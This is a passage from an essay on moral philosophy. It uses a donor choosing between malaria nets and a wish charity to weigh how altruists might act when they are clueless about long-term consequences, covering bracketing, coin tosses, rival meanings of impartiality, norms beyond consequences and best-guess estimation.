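Project B does 20 units of good whatever the weather, and project A does 11. But Dina is the only individual for whom the donor can say which project is better, so bottom-up bracketing favours A. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a top-down version, in which the donor bases her choice on the largest groups of people for whom she can compare the options. Dina, Eli and Fay together are such a group, so she chooses B. In the charity case, the largest such group is the two children, so she still funds the nets.

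The pseudonymous Impartial Partially (2026) defends the bottom-up version in *Bottom-Up Bracketing*. As DiGiovanni summarises the essay, our altruistic reasons come from individual people. Dina has a complaint if the donor picks B, while Eli and Fay can't complain about either project, since neither knows which is better for them. This is a reasonable view of where complaints come from, but it is hard to accept here because the donor knows that if she picks A, either Eli or Fay will have missed a gain of 20.

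Both versions can also give her circular rankings. In another example from Kollin and colleagues, option A gives one person 2, B gives him 1 and C gives him nothing. For a second person, A is worth 2 in wet weather and 10 in dry, B is worth 20 and 2, and C is worth 10 and 20. Bracketing favours A over B, because it is clear only for the first person which option is better. It favours B over C for the same reason. But C is better than A, because the second person certainly gains more than the first loses. Someone who followed these rankings one trade at a time could end up with a slightly worse version of what she started with. Kollin and colleagues answer that she should first discard any plan that is worse in total than another she could carry out. Since C is available, this rules out plans that end with A. She then uses bracketing to choose B over C.

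The philosopher Brian Hedden raises another objection. If two options are incomparable for one person, the reasons on each side don't exactly balance, so a reason from somebody else needn't decide between them. Kollin and colleagues reply that Hedden assumes the account of reasons they reject, because on bottom-up bracketing an unclear effect provides no reason either way. Their position is consistent, but their main support for it is that it gives the answers people find intuitive in cases like the donor's.

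### Who counts as one beneficiary

The nets won because the table treats all future people as a single beneficiary. She can get the opposite answer by using a different grouping. In a comment on Aitchison (2026), *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, a reader points out that a child who survives malaria will eat animals, many of which will have suffered on farms.

Suppose the nets are worth 10 to the child and −15 to the animals the child will eat, and that all their other effects could be worth anything from −100 to 100. If the donor separates the child from everything else, she sets aside everything else and funds the nets. If she separates the animals from everything else, she sets aside the child along with the rest, and the nets look harmful. The reader asks what makes the first grouping more legitimate.

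One answer is that the groups should be individuals, because an altruist cares about individuals. That removes the choice between these two groupings, but it still doesn't support the nets, because the child and the animals she eats would both count and the total would be −5.

Individuals are also hard to identify in the far future, since what we do now affects who is born. According to Aldred and Tremlett, Mogensen made this point as a judge. If we give the name Twiggy to whoever would have a welfare of 20 under one option, the other option is guaranteed to be worse for Twiggy. Kollin and colleagues suggest using regions of space and time as the units instead, but someone then has to decide how to divide them up. DiGiovanni thinks moments in a person's life may be the best units.

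He also doubts that the best-supported versions of bracketing would help the donor, and says that Clifton does too, although they both co-wrote the original proposal. The nets seem to be good for some far-future people and bad for others. Each of these people has a definite interest in her choice, so she can't set them aside as unclear cases, and she can't tell how their interests balance. Under bracketing, then, she should fund the nets if "the future" counts as one beneficiary, but she probably gets no answer if it counts as a great many people. Kollin and colleagues' conclusion that bracketing favours near-term causes over attempts to shape the distant future depends on units that keep the distant future separate from the near term.

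### Tossing a coin when guidance runs out

Bracketing gives the donor another way to choose when she can't compare total consequences. The philosopher Marc Moffett argues in a competition entry that altruism doesn't require this comparison.

Moffett starts with a tie. Suppose the donor had good reason to believe that her ideal self would value both charities at exactly 6. She could toss a coin and fund the winner. The result is arbitrary, but her motive is still purely altruistic, because she tosses the coin to do good and has to start somewhere. On Moffett's view, the toss is acceptable because the donor has exhausted the guidance available to her, and this can also happen without a tie. Someone who has checked both charities, compared their near-term effects and looked for any sign of how the long-term effects differ may also have nothing left to consult. If she still can't rank them, she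 may toss a coin too, but only after making these checks.

But a known tie differs from plain ignorance in two relevant ways. In the tie, tossing a coin is worth 6, the same as funding either charity, so she gives up nothing in expectation. On the figures in the first table, an even toss between nets and wishes is worth anywhere from −27 to 10.5, so she can't say it is as good as funding wishes, which is worth 6. One extra unit of benefit on either side would also settle the choice in a tie, but it would not when she is ignorant.

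Even in a tie, the coin doesn't give her grounds for thinking the winner will do more good. If it had landed the other way, she would have funded the other charity for the same reasons. Moffett counts the result as a justified preference, but it seems more accurate to say that she was justified in picking one. DiGiovanni can accept that, since his conclusion is about preferences and doesn't rule out acting.

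Moffett would probably say this donor shouldn't toss a coin. He counts near-term effects as guidance she must use, and says that nobody may toss a coin between feeding people and burning money. That favours the nets. However, she also has the information that made her hesitate, such as that survivors use resources and that p might be above 0.36. To decide by the near-term effects, she needs a reason to set this information aside. Moffett endorses bracketing for this, so the problem of how to group the effects applies to his argument too.

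He also says that the argument works only if the missing guidance is permanently unavailable, and DiGiovanni has acknowledged that much better models might one day end our cluelessness. This objection seems less damaging than it sounds, because a donor giving this year can't consult a model that nobody has built. Aldred and Tremlett report that the judges found the essay particularly well argued, but less significant for action than some others.

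### Impartiality without every consequence

DiGiovanni's standard covers all consequences because he thinks an impartial person gives weight to everyone affected, however distant. Nicholaos Jones, another philosopher among the EA Forum entrants, replies that impartiality has other meanings and that DiGiovanni hasn't shown why we should accept his. Jones suspects this reading is false, but argues only that it lacks support.

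One alternative comes from the American Bar Association's code for judges, in which being impartial means being competent, diligent and free from bias or improper influence. The donor could meet this standard by comparing the charities' results carefully, without favouring the one her friends run. She would then fund the nets. Jones also points to intelligence analysts, whose rules require them to separate reliable information from assumptions and to explain the important uncertainties, but not to consider every possible consequence of an event.

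But judges have laws that determine which effects of a ruling are relevant, and analysts work on questions that somebody else has defined. The donor has no such instructions, and a standard of fairness and care in considering effects doesn't specify which effects she should consider.

Under Jones's second alternative, an impartial comparison stays the same if we swap which people receive which benefits. Suppose an action gives a living child a benefit of 10 and causes an equal loss to a person in the year 2500. A comparison that covers only this century counts the action as good, but counts it as bad if we swap the two people's gains and losses. So if future people are among those we may swap, this standard is a reason to include them in the comparison.

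A reader objects to the whole strategy on the grounds that overall effects are exactly what he cares about. Jones compares him to someone who insists on reaching his destination in a coal-powered train after learning that coal won't get him there. This is a good reply to someone who wants to be impartial and has never thought about why total consequences should matter, but a poor one to an altruist who wanted to help everyone, because helping distant people was part of her goal.

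### Reasons before totals

Aitchison thinks the donor should start with the reasons for and against the donation, and estimate total welfare only if those reasons allow it. He also doubts that such a total always exists. An evaluator who knew every fact about human happiness and the pain of fish might still have no common scale for adding the two together.

Aitchison works through the example of a £1,000 gift to a malaria charity. The cost to the giver is a modest reason against it. The evidence that nets prevent deaths provides a strong impartial reason in favour. The later effects on politics, the economy and the environment could be good or bad. The suffering of the animals that a surviving child will eat might be a very strong reason against the gift, but nobody knows how many extra animals there would be, which of them are conscious or how much they would suffer. Aitchison thinks that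 a merely imaginable harm doesn't deserve the same standing as a benefit supported by evidence.

This describes the donor's situation well and explains why she shouldn't feel foolish for caring about the child. DiGiovanni denies that such reasons favour the nets on balance, but he doesn't deny that she has them. He also says that there are positive grounds for expecting weighty considerations on both sides, so he isn't relying on mere possibilities.

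Aitchison accepts that we may remain clueless about the overall answer. A reader of his essay asks how anyone is then supposed to decide, and whether the reason concerning animals counts in the final judgement. If it doesn't count, the donor should fund the nets, but then Aitchison has adopted a form of bracketing. If it does count, the donor has a list of reasons and still doesn't know which charity to support.

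### Value that persists

Some actions might be good in the long term because of the way they are good in the short term. If the donor could show this for the nets, she would have grounds for expecting her ideal self to favour them and would not need another standard. The nets are ahead by 9 in the near term, so she would only have to show that their expected long-term effects are not worse than those of wishes by 9 or more, and she could do this without predicting the distant future in detail.

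Moffett's example is education. A child who learns to read can teach herself other things, discover choices she didn't know she had, notice mistakes, and take what she knows wherever she goes. He thinks these features tend to carry the value of education into the future. They belong to education itself, so we can study them without knowing what will happen in a thousand years.

The same features can also carry harm into the future. Jim Buhler, another entrant, objects that education may help people who speed up AI as much as people who make it safe, and could make humans better at farming small animals or spreading wild animal suffering into space. Moffett replies that people generally try to avoid disasters, if only to protect themselves and their families, but have no similar desire to eliminate benefits. He also suggests that lessons in intellectual humility or common biases would be more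 reliably good than education in general.

Self-interest gives people a reason to correct mistakes that hurt them, but it does much less to protect those who can't retaliate or vote, such as farmed animals and people not yet born. Most of the harms on Buhler's list fall on them. Factory farming has lasted for decades even though many people know how the animals live.

Moffett compares his reasoning to mathematical induction, where a property that passes from each step to the next holds for every step. In mathematics, the property is certain to pass on. If instead each stage had a 5 per cent chance of turning a good effect bad or a bad one good, the chance that an effect would be the same as it began would be about 67 per cent after 10 stages and barely above 50 per cent after 50. An effect that began as good could still be slightly more likely to be good than bad, but this would not help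 if the harmful outcomes were larger than the good ones.

Moffett presents this as a research programme and admits that he doesn't know whether the reasons it provides are strong enough for full justification. For now, it gives the donor a reason to look for charities whose benefits lead to further benefits, perhaps a school. Its implications for nets are less clear, because a child must survive to learn anything, but a child who survives will also consume food.

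### Acting on other norms

In *Musings on non-consequentialist altruism under deep unawareness*, DiGiovanni suggests relying on values that never depended on total consequences, such as integrity, care for those we love and "generally not being a jerk". If the donor has told a colleague that she will sponsor his run for the Make-A-Wish Foundation, honesty gives her a reason to do so even if she has no theory of the distant future, and her impartial concern gives her no stronger reason to break her word.

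If she has made no promises, compassion is the obvious norm to turn to, but what it requires is less clear. The writer Magnus Vinding argues that if we come across a stranger in torment, we should help, even if we can't say whether this makes the world better overall. DiGiovanni shares this intuition, but he worries that it is suspiciously convenient for altruists to carry on with the same projects after losing their original justification for them.

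He therefore sets three conditions. The group she is trying to help must be a natural one, not one contrived to make the project look good. She must have grounds for expecting to help that group overall. And she must not expect large effects of unclear value on others whose interests are just as foreseeable. He thinks research into humane ways of slaughtering invertebrates meets these conditions, at least in the near term. Campaigning for vegan diets meets them less well, because eating less meat frees farmland that may then support more wild insects, and he finds this effect not much more speculative than the benefit to farmed animals.

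Children at risk of malaria are a natural group, and nets help them. Whether the nets meet the last condition depends on how foreseeable she thinks their effects on farmed animals are. Granting a wish also helps a natural group and has fewer such side effects. So the conditions may allow her to fund wishes while leaving the nets in doubt, which is an odd result for a principle based on compassion.

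DiGiovanni has a deeper worry about helping strangers because they are nearby or easy to notice. If suffering matters wherever it occurs, favouring these strangers looks arbitrary. Favouring a friend isn't arbitrary in that way, because the relationship itself is a reason to put the friend first. He says he finds the situation unsettling and isn't sure how far he endorses the intuition about strangers.

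In *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, Tremlett (2026) reports a further problem identified by one of the competition's judges. Any plausible moral view seems to need some limited concern for consequences, since you should save two drowning children rather than one if all else is equal. The donor relies on the same kind of comparison if she thinks compassion favours saving a life over granting a wish. She then has to explain why she can consider only the effects on the two children, which is the problem that bracketing was meant to solve.

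### Acting on a best guess

Other critics think she should estimate p as well as she can and act on that estimate. If her best guess is 0.34, the nets are worth 9 and she should fund them. If it is 0.4, the nets are worth 0 and she should fund wishes.

Michael Dickens defends this policy by arguing that a decision can lack a formal justification without being arbitrary. People choose sandwiches without proving that every unknown danger is negligible, and he thinks they can trust a best guess about the total good in the same way. DiGiovanni agrees that no formal proof is necessary, but says the two cases differ in degree. For him, a verdict is arbitrary if, all things considered, the person making it has no more justification for it than for a rival verdict. The donor seems to be in that position, since she would struggle to defend 0.34 over 0.4.

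Vinding thinks the problem is requiring one option to be better on every reasonable estimate. Under DiGiovanni's rule, an action that might save a group from a lifetime of torture, and at worst might add a nanosecond of it, is incomparable with doing nothing. Vinding proposes that preferences should come in degrees. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of the two options' ranges by half the sum of the ranges' widths.

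The torture case is a serious problem for DiGiovanni's rule, but under this formula the donor should strongly favour wishes over nets, the reverse of what bracketing recommended. The nets' range has a midpoint of −22.5 and wishes are worth exactly 6, so the score for nets over wishes is −28.5 ÷ 37.5 = −0.76. If p could instead be anything from 0.2 to 0.4, the score would be 0.6, which favours the nets. The answer therefore depends on the edges of the range, and Clifton's main doubt about the proposal is that such edges are hopelessly fuzzy in practice.

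Thornley's winning essay makes the narrower claim that some impartial preferences are justified if the donor can identify real options that are never best. Suppose charity A is worth 10 if the future goes one way and nothing if it goes the other, charity B is the reverse, and charity C is worth 4 in both cases. C is never the best option, because tossing a coin between A and B has an expected value of 5 whatever the probabilities. The donor should therefore prefer the toss to C. Thornley suggests excluding options like C and choosing one that is uniquely best on some reasonable set of probabilities, perhaps the set the donor would give if forced to name numbers. Nets and wishes both qualify, so the choice between them would depend on her forced guess. Clifton considers this very weak support, because an option that is best on one set of probabilities can be terrible on another.

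The last defence of acting on an estimate is openly pragmatic. Toby Crisford, another shortlisted entrant, proposes that she start by assuming that the differences between actions are usually small, so that only solid evidence can move her estimate far from zero. Suppose she expects any such difference to be around 3 in size. She estimates from trials that nets are better by 9 in the near term, give or take 1, and from a speculative argument that they are worse by 60 in the long term, give or take 100. The standard formula for combining an estimate with a starting assumption shrinks the first figure only to about 8.1 but the second to about −0.05, so she should fund the nets.

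Crisford admits that nobody can show this starting assumption is correct. He recommends it because it makes good decisions possible, and compares the donor to a gambler who has seen 99 red balls from a box of 100 and must bet on the colour of the last. If every arrangement of red and blue was equally likely at the start, the last ball is still as likely to be blue as red, but if simple patterns were more likely, it is almost certainly red. The gambler can't tell which assumption is right, but he can use what he has seen only if there is a pattern, so he bets on red.

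At even odds, that bet is safe because he loses nothing in expectation by choosing red over blue if there is no pattern. The donor has no such guarantee, because if she assumes that long-term effects are small and they are in fact enormous, the nets could be far worse than wishes, or far better.
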